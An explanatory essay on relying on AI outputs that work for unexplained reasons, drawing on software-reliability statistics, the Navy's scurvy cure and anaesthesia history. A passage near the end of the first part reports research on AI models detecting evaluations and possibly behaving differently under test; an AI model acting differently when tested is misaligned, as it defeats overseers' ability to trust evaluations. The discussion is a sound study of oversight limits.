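# Overseeing AI outputs that work for reasons no human can explain

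## What it means to rely on something no one can explain

An unexplained output is a design, forecast, proof or decision that works although no human can say why. The drug modafinil is an example. Doctors prescribe it, under the brand name Provigil, to keep people awake, and it does. *Provigil PI*, the 2007 prescribing information, with wording approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), contains the sentence "The precise mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." It then lists candidates that researchers had more or less ruled out, including eight kinds of receptor that the drug barely interacts with, among them those for dopamine and serotonin.

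Artificial intelligence (AI) has made outputs of this kind common. Chess players have had them for years. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter describes how grandmasters study chess engines' moves and have become stronger than any earlier generation. They often can't say why an engine's move is good, but they trust it because the engine wins. AI systems now also produce radio components, weather forecasts, mathematical proofs and computer code that pass the available tests but that nobody can fully explain. Like the doctor prescribing modafinil, people who use these outputs have to judge whether something will keep working without an explanation of why it works.

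A mechanism is the chain of causes by which something produces its effect. When nobody knows the mechanism, people can still use empirical validation, which means showing that something works by measuring results, without relying on an explanation. Drug discovery has long worked this way. A company tests new substances on mice, takes the ones that help and do no obvious harm into human trials, and can win approval if the patients do well, even if nobody has worked out the chemistry.

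Validation shows that a thing works under particular conditions, which are its tested range. A two-month trial of a drug on healthy adults at one dose doesn't show whether the drug works for children, at double the dose or over ten years of use. What the testers measured also matters. They could care about how often patients fall asleep at the wheel but measure how long volunteers stay awake in a quiet room, which takes an afternoon. The time in the quiet room is then a surrogate measure, an easily measured quantity used in place of the result that matters. It might track that result closely or hardly at all.

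Staged rollout and monitoring make up for some of this. Staged rollout means widening use in steps, each dependent on the results of the last, with a way to stop or go back. Monitoring means continuing to measure results and harms after adoption. It reveals many harmful drug interactions that trials miss because they can't test every combination.

### Four ways to lack an explanation

"Nobody knows why it works" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

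Scientists don't know how modafinil works. Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years and that researchers still don't fully understand. Ordinary research can close this kind of gap, though it may be slow. Chemists discovered aspirin in the late 19th century, and researchers explained how it works in the late 20th.

A chess engine's move is different because we aren't missing any facts about chess, whose rules fit on a page. Similarly, physicists know the laws that govern a circuit designed by computer search, but engineers still can't say why its particular arrangement of metal works. More physics wouldn't help, because what they lack is a description short enough for a person to follow.

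Sometimes someone knows why a product works but won't say. Volkswagen's engineers knew why its diesel cars did so well in emissions tests, and the regulators didn't. The remedy in such cases is a legal power to inspect, though a customer may not be able to tell a supplier who won't explain a product from one who can't.

Sometimes the accepted explanation is wrong, as when naval physicians attributed lemon juice's effect on scurvy to its acidity. This is probably the hardest situation to notice, because people who think they have an explanation don't look for another, and they rely on the wrong one when they apply the remedy in new conditions.

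All four concern the output and reveal little about whether anyone can see inside the system that produced it. Carter treats these as separate problems. An opaque model is a system whose inner workings people can't interpret, such as a large neural network. It can still produce a clear output, such as a ten-line proof that any mathematics student can check. Conversely, a programmer can read every line of a simple search program that tries a billion designs and keeps the best, yet not understand the design it keeps. So research into the insides of AI models might succeed and still leave users with designs they don't understand.

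### Intellectual debt

The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain named the general condition in *Intellectual Debt* (2022), which begins with the Provigil label. Intellectual debt is the gap left when people use an answer before anyone has a theory of why it works. Zittrain chose the word "debt" with some care, since a loan can be well worth taking. Refusing a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown would be silly, and people benefited from aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain it. Zittrain worries about how much intellectual debt societies are now taking on, because machine learning brings the drug industry's habit of finding answers first and explanations later to almost every other field.

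Part of his argument concerns unusual conditions. Without a theory, it is hard to predict where an answer will stop working. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image classifier became certain that it was looking at guacamole. They also painted a model turtle that the classifier took for a rifle from every angle. The classifier's good record on ordinary photographs had given no hint of this. A theory also works as an alarm, on Zittrain's account: when its predictions start to fail, people know that something has changed. (A wrong theory can presumably switch the alarm off, if people explain the failures away.)

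Zittrain's other main worry is that unexplained answers interact. With drugs, the number of combinations to test grows exponentially. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, and over a million combinations if a patient might take any number of them together. Software has the same problem, with fewer people watching for it. Zittrain cites the biologist Michael Eisen, who in 2011 found an ordinary used book about fly genetics on Amazon for $1.7 million. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of its rival's, while the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27% per round, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

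The story supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Zittrain wants. Both pricing rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices, so neither was an unexplained answer. Nobody was watching how the two rules worked together, and a price limit or a weekly look at the listings would have caught the problem. The story does show that explaining each part doesn't explain the whole, and diagnosis would probably take longer if the parts were opaque too. Zittrain adds that this sort of debt builds up between systems, where no single owner is responsible for it.

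He also fears that research will change, because companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that lack a theory, while the academics who would want to supply one never see the data. He therefore proposes a public balance sheet of intellectual debt, which would record where people have used unexplained answers, with data sets and algorithms held in escrow so that scholars can examine them. A related proposal would label findings that are verified but not understood. Finding a theory should be more urgent when the stakes are higher, so an unexplained health prediction needs one even though an unexplained pizza recipe does not.

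### What a clean run of tests shows

Others would put the effort into checking answers instead. In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) sort AI systems by whether they are valid, meaning reliable and consistent, and whether they are explainable. For systems that are valid but not explainable, which they call "valid-opaque", they recommend validation by independent bodies before and after deployment. They mention medical diagnosis, where some hold that accuracy matters more than explanation. They note that explanations can also do harm by raising people's trust in wrong recommendations. But they warn that validation must not excuse opacity where a developer could explain a system at reasonable cost.

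However, their scheme treats validity as something a system either has or lacks, and they leave the question of how far anyone can assess it to future research. Statisticians have an answer for the simplest case. Suppose a thing fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers see no failures in n independent trials. Statisticians can then work out how large p could still be.

The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the one for which

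(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So −np ≈ −3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They credited the statistician Hanley and described it as a good approximation for n above 30.

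After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.994%). At this level of confidence, 300 perfect results cannot support a stronger claim. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but something that fails once in every 150 uses would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 13% of the time. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take 3/0.000001, or three million, trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

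| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

People overlook this even when lives depend on it. Eypasch and colleagues examined well-known published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel, and one group of surgeons had gone on to call the technique "the method of choice". Yet the upper bounds on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the series. The highest bound corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients.

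### Why testing runs out

A 1% bound is enough for some purposes but useless for an aircraft's flight controls. In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that no feasible amount of testing would be enough for that kind of software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered testing software as a black box, which means feeding it inputs and checking the outputs without looking inside. People must test an unexplained output the same way. If a system's probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

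They then considered the obvious solutions. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs had cut one program's failure rate from nearly every input to fewer than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People find the same things hard, so they make mistakes in the same places. This is a reason to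 worry about using one AI system to check another's output.

Butler and Finelli did allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested fast. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. This didn't help NASA, because flight controls handle ten inputs a second, but it could matter a good deal for AI outputs that a computer can test in simulation.

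Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They first defended the required limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They then argued that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours, so the observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before expecting even odds of a billion more.

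To do better, the observer needs some other reason for confidence, and an explanation can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in older kinds of engineering, much of the confidence in a new design comes from a well-understood theory for predicting its behaviour. Engineers can also build in a safety margin, because a bridge that holds 50 tonnes will hold 40. Software offers much less assurance of this kind, since a tiny change of input can produce a completely different result. An unexplained output offers even less, because nobody has a theory of why it works. A good track record for the method that produced it helps only modestly. After ten successes in ten attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a one in twelve chance that the next attempt fails.

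The argument has held up well, with some adjustments. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by it but said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, contrary to what some of their supporters had claimed. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Fast computers had made enormous simulated test runs possible, and the doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program checking the results did so correctly. For self-driving cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes one failure per 100 million miles as the standard of an average human driver. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 300 million failure-free miles to show that it meets this standard, and strictly speaking, any change to the software restarts the count. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes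 a way to estimate the reliability of machine-learning components, still treats proof by mileage alone as infeasible for rare catastrophes.

The remaining option is to deploy gradually, with less than full proof. Littlewood and Strigini suggested accepting a looser requirement early in a system's life, as an open political decision about risk. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a more detailed version by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". In this staged rollout, the operator uses calculations to predict safe operation over only a short period, limits use accordingly, and extends the period as the system operates without failures. This limits the harm from a bad system while evidence accumulates, but people in the early stages still bear a risk that nobody has measured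 well.

### What the bound takes for granted

Besides the problem of the size of n, the 3/n bound depends on assumptions that no amount of testing can establish by itself.

Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of the inputs a system will meet in operation, and they note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Evidence from one setting can support a claim about another, but only with an argument for why it applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which autonomous vehicles move to an area where adverse situations make up 9% of scenarios, down from 14% in the old area. With 200 clean scenarios in the new area, adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one raises confidence in the safety claim from 0.844 to about 0.899, and adding more from the old area would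 barely raise it further. The gain is limited even though the new conditions are easier. For an unexplained output, it will often be unclear which differences between settings matter, because knowing that usually takes some idea of the mechanism.

The testers also have to measure the right outcome, and they can fail to do so if they use a surrogate measure or keep careless records. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to let a manoeuvre go ahead or to intervene. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes four mistakes: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish the needless interventions, which are a nuisance, from the missed dangers, which can lead to a crash. They show that such records can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the analyst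 tries to use them cautiously. Even with better logs, if the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, someone still has to work out what would have happened had it not braked.

Finally, the thing under test must not behave differently because it is being tested. Molecules and bridges meet this condition, but software may not, because a program can contain instructions for detecting a test, and an AI model may learn to detect one without anybody having written such instructions. Test recognition means detecting a test and behaving differently as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only the detection in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three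 commercial families, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether models that detect a test behave differently as a result, but evaluators are still worried. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists models' growing ability to tell tests from real use among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because its outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. If a system behaves differently under test, three million clean trials put a bound of one in a million on its failure rate in tests but not in real use.

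## Scurvy: a cure that worked, was misexplained and was lost

Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C, which the human body can't make and must get from fresh food. The gums swell and soften, the teeth loosen, the legs darken, and the patient eventually dies. Fresh fruit reverses it within days. From 1795 the Royal Navy used lemon juice as a remedy, which worked extremely well for reasons nobody understood. Around 1860 the Navy replaced it with a drink that hardly worked, and took decades to find out.

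### Twelve men on the Salisbury

In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments aboard HMS Salisbury. *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of his 1753 treatise, describes how he chose twelve patients whose cases were as alike as he could find, housed them together and fed them the same meals. He gave each treatment to two men for a fortnight, except the fruit, which ran out after six days.

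| Daily treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| A quart of cider | Some improvement |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Cleaner mouths, nothing else |
| Vinegar | No notable change |
| Sea water | No notable change |
| Two oranges and a lemon | One man fit for duty in six days, the other soon nursing the rest |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with a sour tamarind drink | No notable change |

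Two men per treatment is a tiny sample, but the effect was too large and fast to dismiss easily. The trial couldn't show which property of the fruit mattered. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy* (1975), points out that Lind gave no reason for his choice of remedies and succeeded because one of the six happened to contain vitamin C. If he had chosen from the folk remedies in John Wesley's popular medical manual, such as nettle juice and cress, all twelve men would probably have recovered and he would have learned very little.

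Lind's own account of the trial contained some evidence against the later idea that lemons worked because they were acidic. Six of his patients took sulphuric acid, vinegar or a tamarind drink. All three were sour, and none did much for scurvy.

Lind's *A Treatise of the Scurvy* calls moisture the "principal and main predisposing cause" of the disease. Lind thought that damp air, especially cold damp air, obstructed perspiration and weakened digestion. He considered and rejected the idea that scurvy came simply from a lack of greens. Hemilä (2022), in *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*, quotes his reasons: ancient cities had held out under siege for months without vegetables, yet no ancient writer described scurvy, and many Scottish highlanders went without greens for half the year and stayed well. These objections were reasonable, because Lind had no way of knowing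 that fresh meat and milk also contain some vitamin C.

Lind also proposed a way to carry citrus on long voyages. He simmered the juice for hours into a syrup called a "rob", and wrote that one quart bottle would preserve the acid and virtues of twelve dozen lemons or oranges for several years. Hughes followed the recipe with oranges and measured the vitamin C. Half of it was lost in the cooking, and after 28 days at room temperature only 13% was left. The newly made syrup still had five times as much vitamin C by volume as fresh juice, so a trial of fresh syrup on land would probably have gone well. But that trial would have tested syrup only a few days old, and the Navy needed it to last for months.

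Historians disagree about how much credit Lind deserves. The James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?* mentions an allegation that he made up the trial, because his patients don't appear on the ship's sick list. It also argues that he never clearly stated that citrus juice cures scurvy. That seems too strong, since he called oranges and lemons "the most effectual remedies for this distemper at sea". But he also recommended many useless remedies, and a reader of his long book could easily have been unsure what to do.

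### From one voyage to a daily ration

Lind published the trial in 1753, and the Navy took another 42 years to act on it. The historian Ulrich Tröhler, in a commentary for the James Lind Library (2003), thinks the naval medical board behaved reasonably for much of that time, though many writers have treated the delay as a scandal. The board was receiving many suggestions about scurvy, lemon juice was an old idea, and the syrup Lind recommended didn't work.

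Captain James Cook's success also made the cure harder to identify. On his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, he lost nobody to scurvy. He had given his crew fresh greens whenever he could find them, along with sauerkraut, a malt drink and citrus syrup, so nobody could tell which of these had helped. Cook praised the malt, which was cheap and easy to store, and had a low opinion of the syrup, which was made from boiled-down juice. The Navy accepted his judgment and treated the syrup's failure as evidence against citrus in general.

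In 1794 HMS Suffolk sailed to Madras with lemon juice in the men's daily grog. The voyage lasted 23 weeks and the crew stayed free of scurvy, according to Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953). Tröhler gives 19 weeks. The physician Gilbert Blane used the result to persuade the Admiralty, which ran the Navy, to approve a general issue of lemon juice in 1795. This was a crude staged rollout, in which the Navy tried the juice on one long voyage before issuing it to the whole fleet. Sailors received an ounce a day once they had been at sea for two weeks. Haslar, the Navy's main hospital, admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810.

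Doctors at the time used "scurvy" loosely, so some of the 1,457 may have had something else, but a change in labels can't explain so large a fall. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Influence of Scurvy upon Maritime History* (1940) quotes Robert Finlayson, a naval surgeon of the period, who reported that experienced officers thought the long blockades of France would have been impossible without the fall in scurvy.

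### How the cure stopped working

People wanted to know what in the juice cured scurvy, and the obvious candidate was the acid. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, which worked as well as fresh fruit. A ship's surgeon told him that patients taking the crystals were returning to duty while others, on ordinary lemon juice, stayed on the sick list. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so it cannot have cured the men. The crystals may have been impure, or the men may have eaten fresh food that nobody recorded. Either way, an apparently successful trial supported the mistaken belief that the acid was the cure.

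Acidity became, in effect, a surrogate measure for preventing scurvy, and it misled the Navy much as surrogate measures later misled doctors testing heart-rhythm drugs. Around 1860 the Admiralty began buying West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons. Maciej Cegłowski, writing on Idle Words in 2010, says the motive was mainly colonial, since the limes came from British plantations. People also used "lemon" and "lime" interchangeably, so the change may have seemed minor. Limes are also more acidic, so according to the prevailing theory they would work better.

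Fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the potency of fresh lemon juice. According to a history of scurvy by the sailing ship Bark Europa, the Suffolk's ration of two-thirds of an ounce of lemon juice contained about 10 milligrams of vitamin C. At that strength, an ounce of lemon juice would contain roughly 15 milligrams, and an ounce of fresh lime juice less than 4. Hughes puts the daily amount that prevents scurvy at 5 to 10 milligrams, so an ounce of lemon juice left some margin for spoilage, but an ounce of lime juice was too weak even when fresh.

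Suppliers left the lime juice in settling tanks open to the air and pumped it through copper pipes. Both air and copper destroy vitamin C, but neither made the juice less sour.

The Navy might still have noticed if its sailors had started falling ill. But steamships had shortened voyages, and scurvy is slow to develop. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (Chick and Smith, 1918) notes that it can take four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. Most crews now reached fresh food well before that, so they would have stayed healthy whether they drank lemon juice, lime juice or neither.

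The low number of cases was good evidence that the ration worked until voyages got shorter. As an invented example, suppose the Admiralty had counted 3,000 voyages without scurvy. By the rule of three, it could have put the failure rate below one in 1,000. But if only ten of those crews had gone without fresh food long enough to fall ill, only ten voyages tested the juice, and the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 26%.

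### The Nares expedition and the turn to tainted food

In 1875 the Admiralty sent two ships under George Nares towards the North Pole. After a winter in the ice, sledging parties set out in April 1876, and scurvy appeared in one of them within about ten days. Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee*, the record of a House of Commons debate in 1877, gives 60 cases, 58 of them among the sledging men, and three deaths. Nares had doubled the men's lime juice ration for a while beforehand, then left the juice off the sledges because it froze solid and would have taken extra fuel to melt.

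A committee of inquiry wrongly concluded that the missing juice was to blame, though Chick later wrote that it had reached no satisfactory conclusion. If scurvy takes months to develop, men who fell ill after ten days must already have been short of vitamin C when they left the ship, even though they had been drinking lime juice there every day. Nares had first thought that the men set out with early scurvy and that hard labour brought it out, but he changed his mind during the inquiry. One of his officers, Captain Markham, denied that lime juice had any value, and the MP Lyon Playfair treated this as obstinacy.

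Playfair asked what the Admiralty would do about the findings. According to Hansard, its spokesman answered that no immediate steps were necessary because it had no plans for another Arctic expedition. Playfair then urged it to test lozenges of concentrated lime juice, citing Lind's syrup as proof that juice could be concentrated. He wanted to know whether the lozenges would work as well as ordinary lime juice. They might have passed that test without preventing scurvy, because ordinary lime juice gave little protection itself.

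Doubts about the juice grew, and they were justified. Idle Words describes an Arctic expedition of the 1890s whose doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, watched the ship's crew swallow their lime juice each day. The crew lived on preserved meat. All of them got scurvy, and two died. The expedition's land party ate fresh polar bear and stayed well. Koettlitz concluded that remedies like lime juice were a delusion and that the real cause was ptomaine, a poison that bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat. This explanation fitted what he had seen, and it was plausible at the time because bacteria had recently been found to cause several other diseases.

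Robert Scott took Koettlitz to the Antarctic in 1901 and had his medical staff inspect every tin of food as it was opened. A sledging party came back with scurvy anyway. This failed prediction, the alarm Zittrain describes, should have warned Scott that something was wrong, but he supposed that the poison must be harmful in amounts too small to taste. Fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured the crew. For his next sledge journey he replaced preserved meat with seal meat boiled repeatedly to save weight, which destroyed its vitamin C, and he and both his companions developed scurvy. By 1911, the doctor on his last expedition favoured a theory that scurvy came from too much acid in the blood, although acid had been thought to be the cure just over a century earlier.

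The damage extended beyond explorers. Chick describes how scurvy appeared in bottle-fed babies in the late 19th century, when families began heating cow's milk to kill germs. Cases rose as the heating became more thorough.

### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

The Norwegian government, worried about a disease on its ships, asked the scientist Axel Holst and his colleagues to investigate. In 1907 Holst and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only grain developed something very like human scurvy, with loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones. Adding fresh cabbage or fruit juice to the grain prevented it. Vegetables that had been dried or cooked for a long time worked much less well. Holst and Frølich were lucky to have chosen guinea pigs, which, unlike most mammals, can't make their own vitamin C.

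Researchers could now measure how well a food protected against scurvy without waiting for sailors to fall ill. During the First World War, army doctors reported that lime juice was failing to protect troops in the Middle East. Harriette Chick and her colleagues at London's Lister Institute tested the juice on guinea pigs and monkeys. Official army and navy samples of it had no measurable effect. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice.

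The chemist Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C in 1928 without knowing what it was, and showed in 1932 that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, writes that most people had accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but some held out until the vitamin was isolated. Vitamin C is itself an acid, ascorbic acid, and it survives better in sour juices, as Holst and Frølich had noticed. Sourness and protection against scurvy therefore did tend to go together, which makes the original mistake more understandable.

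### What the Navy could have done without an explanation

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (2024) uses scurvy to show the harm done by a missing explanation, since nobody could say why boiling or copper ruined the juice, or why lemons worked better than limes. But the Navy only needed to know that the new juice was failing, and it could have found that out by Lind's methods.

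The Navy could have forbidden untested substitutions and treated lime juice as a new remedy until someone had compared it with lemon juice. Patients were available, because merchant ships still had outbreaks long after the Navy's had stopped. Giving six patients lemon juice and six stale lime juice for a fortnight would probably have been enough to show that the lime juice was worse. The hard part is recognising a substitution. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody could tell that a copper pipe mattered and the colour of the cask didn't, so a safe rule would have had to cover every change in the fruit, processing and storage. Testing every change would have been slow and expensive, and officials would have been tempted to exempt those that looked trivial.

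It could also have retested each supply, preferably with juice that had already spent months at sea. Before 1907 this would have meant testing on patients, so it could only have been done occasionally. Testing later became routine enough to check a single explorer's bottle. Augustine Courtauld spent seven months in Greenland in 1930-31 on a diet whose only vitamin C came from a daily spoonful of concentrated lemon juice. He stayed healthy, and tests on his return showed that the juice had kept its full strength.

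Finally, the Navy could have kept monitoring a group in which the juice's failure would be noticeable. Whalers and polar crews still spent many months without fresh food, so a trial wouldn't have required depriving anyone. The Admiralty only had to record which juice each ship carried and count the cases of scurvy, with fresh food in reserve. HMS Investigator had gone to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, and more than two years passed before scurvy appeared. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, credited this to hygienic measures such as dry decks, flannel and keeping the men cheerful. Nares's men, with lime juice, fell ill after one winter. Two voyages couldn't have settled the matter, but they could have prompted a trial. The Admiralty held the records of both voyages for some forty years before a researcher working with Chick compared them and noticed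 that the fruit had changed.

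## General anaesthesia: adopted within months, made safer by watching patients

General anaesthetics make patients unconscious so that surgeons can operate without causing pain. Doctors have used them since the 1840s, but researchers still don't agree on how they work. Anaesthesia became very safe anyway, while the Navy's lime juice failed for decades without anyone noticing. Much of the difference is that an anaesthetist can usually see within minutes whether the drug is working and whether it is harming the patient.

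On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether vapour to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut into a tumour on his neck. The patient reportedly said afterwards that it felt as if his neck had been scratched. The practice spread to Europe and beyond within months (Gravenstein, 1999, *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia*), whereas the Navy had taken 48 years to act on Lind's trial.

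Nobody ran a trial of ether before surgeons adopted it. Nobody needed one to tell whether it worked, because a patient either lay still under the knife or didn't. The risk of death was harder to judge. By the rule of three, a surgeon who had given ether to 100 patients without losing any could only rule out a death rate above 3%. But patients were comparing that risk with surgery while awake, and Gravenstein suggests that someone facing such surgery might have thought a 99% chance of surviving the anaesthetic extraordinarily safe.

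### Chloroform and the control of dose

In 1847 James Young Simpson of Edinburgh introduced chloroform, which is more potent than ether and doesn't catch fire. It soon replaced ether in most of Europe. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old from near Newcastle, breathed chloroform from a cloth before an operation to remove a toenail. Her arm went rigid after half a minute, the surgeon began to operate, and she died two minutes later.

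John Snow, the London doctor better known for his work on cholera, thought that such deaths came from giving the drug too fast. A cloth delivers vapour at an uncontrolled strength that changes with room temperature. *Memorials to John Snow* describes the equipment he built to mix an accurate dose of ether with air, allowing for temperature. He then took the same approach to chloroform and ran many animal experiments to find the safest way to give it. *Dr. John Snow*, an 1858 obituary, reports only one chloroform death among his own patients. He needed to know how the effect of each drug changed with the dose, and he could measure that without knowing how either drug caused unconsciousness.

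Snow's statistical argument for the inhaler was weak. In *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851), he listed the known deaths and argued that the list alone proved the handkerchief more dangerous. Of the first eleven patients, eight had breathed chloroform from a handkerchief or napkin, and two had used an inhaler without a doctor giving the chloroform. But the list doesn't show how many people had survived each method. If most doctors used handkerchiefs, most deaths would involve handkerchiefs even if the two methods were equally safe. *The Risks of Anesthesia*, a note from 1896, made this objection to a newer list, in which 52 of the year's 61 British anaesthetic deaths were attributed to chloroform.

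Better evidence for Snow's view came from the timing of the deaths. Richardson, in *Administration of Anæsthetics* (1895), counted 48 recorded deaths in a year, 37 of them before the surgeon began. Surgery can't have killed those patients, and a careless dose is most likely at the start of an anaesthetic. Simpson at first agreed with Snow about speed but later changed his mind, and Richardson describes a long dispute between the two sides.

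### From fat to proteins

Around 1900, Meyer and Overton noticed that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the less of it a patient needs. Nerve cells have fatty outer membranes, so the obvious theory was that anaesthetics dissolve in the membrane and disturb it. *General Anesthetics* (2025) describes later versions of the theory, in which the drug makes the membrane swell or changes its thickness or elasticity.

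In 1984 Franks and Lieb showed that halothane, an anaesthetic gas, could cut the activity of purified proteins by up to half at the concentrations that make people unconscious. One of these proteins makes fireflies glow. The experiment used no membrane, so the drug must have acted on the proteins directly. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* (2025) credits this result with turning researchers towards proteins. They have since concentrated on ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of nerve cells, but it is unclear which of these targets matter most, according to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025).

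Scientists are also still investigating the membrane theory. Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, found that anaesthetics at clinical doses let the molecules of a cell membrane move more freely, and that the effect wears off when the drug is gone. They still call the mechanism a mystery. *A Comparative Study of Common Anesthetics Propofol, Sevoflurane, Isoflurane and Ketamine* notes that some scientists doubt such changes are large enough to affect the ion channels. The mechanism is also harder to identify because the drugs have so little in common chemically, ranging from ether to xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything.

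Anaesthetists could keep working through all this because they set the dose mainly by how the patient responds. A wrong theory about membranes would not have stopped them noticing that a patient had woken up. The Navy's wrong theory about acid did more damage because the Navy used it to choose which fruit to buy.

### Counting the deaths

To know how dangerous anaesthetics were, doctors needed the number of patients as well as the number of deaths. *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether*, a survey of 209,893 cases, rejected any report that lacked either figure. But it accepted doctors' estimates of how many anaesthetics they gave if their hospital kept no reliable records.

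Reported death rates varied widely. Morgan's *The Administration of Anesthetics* (1895) cites a British army surgeon who had seen chloroform given over 50,000 times without a death, a US army rate of one death in 2,000, and a doctor who had lost one patient in 145. At the US army's rate, the British surgeon should have seen about 25 deaths, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 70 billion, so luck can't explain the gap. Morgan attributed the gap to technique, but he also complained that doctors were unwilling to report deaths, and nobody could tell how much of the difference came from each.

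Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) was the first very large modern study of these deaths. They reviewed 599,548 anaesthetics given at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and looked for the main cause of each of the 7,977 deaths that followed. Most of the patients had died of the disease that brought them to hospital. Anaesthesia accounted for one death in every 1,560 patients. Beecher and Todd calculated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952, and called anaesthetic deaths a major public health problem.

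Recent rates are far lower. The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA) collects reports of deaths from regional committees, which judge how far anaesthesia was to blame. ANZCA's *Safety of anaesthesia* gives 164 deaths related to anaesthesia among about 10.5 million Australian procedures in 2018–2020, or 1 in 63,999. The committees were reasonably certain that anaesthesia alone was the cause in only 30 of these, or about 1 in 350,000 procedures, though the college's key findings give the rate for such deaths as 1 in 63,999. In Britain, the Royal College of Anaesthetists spent a year from June 2021 counting cardiac arrests from any cause during a procedure or in the 24 hours after it. One patient in 12,967 died at the initial arrest.

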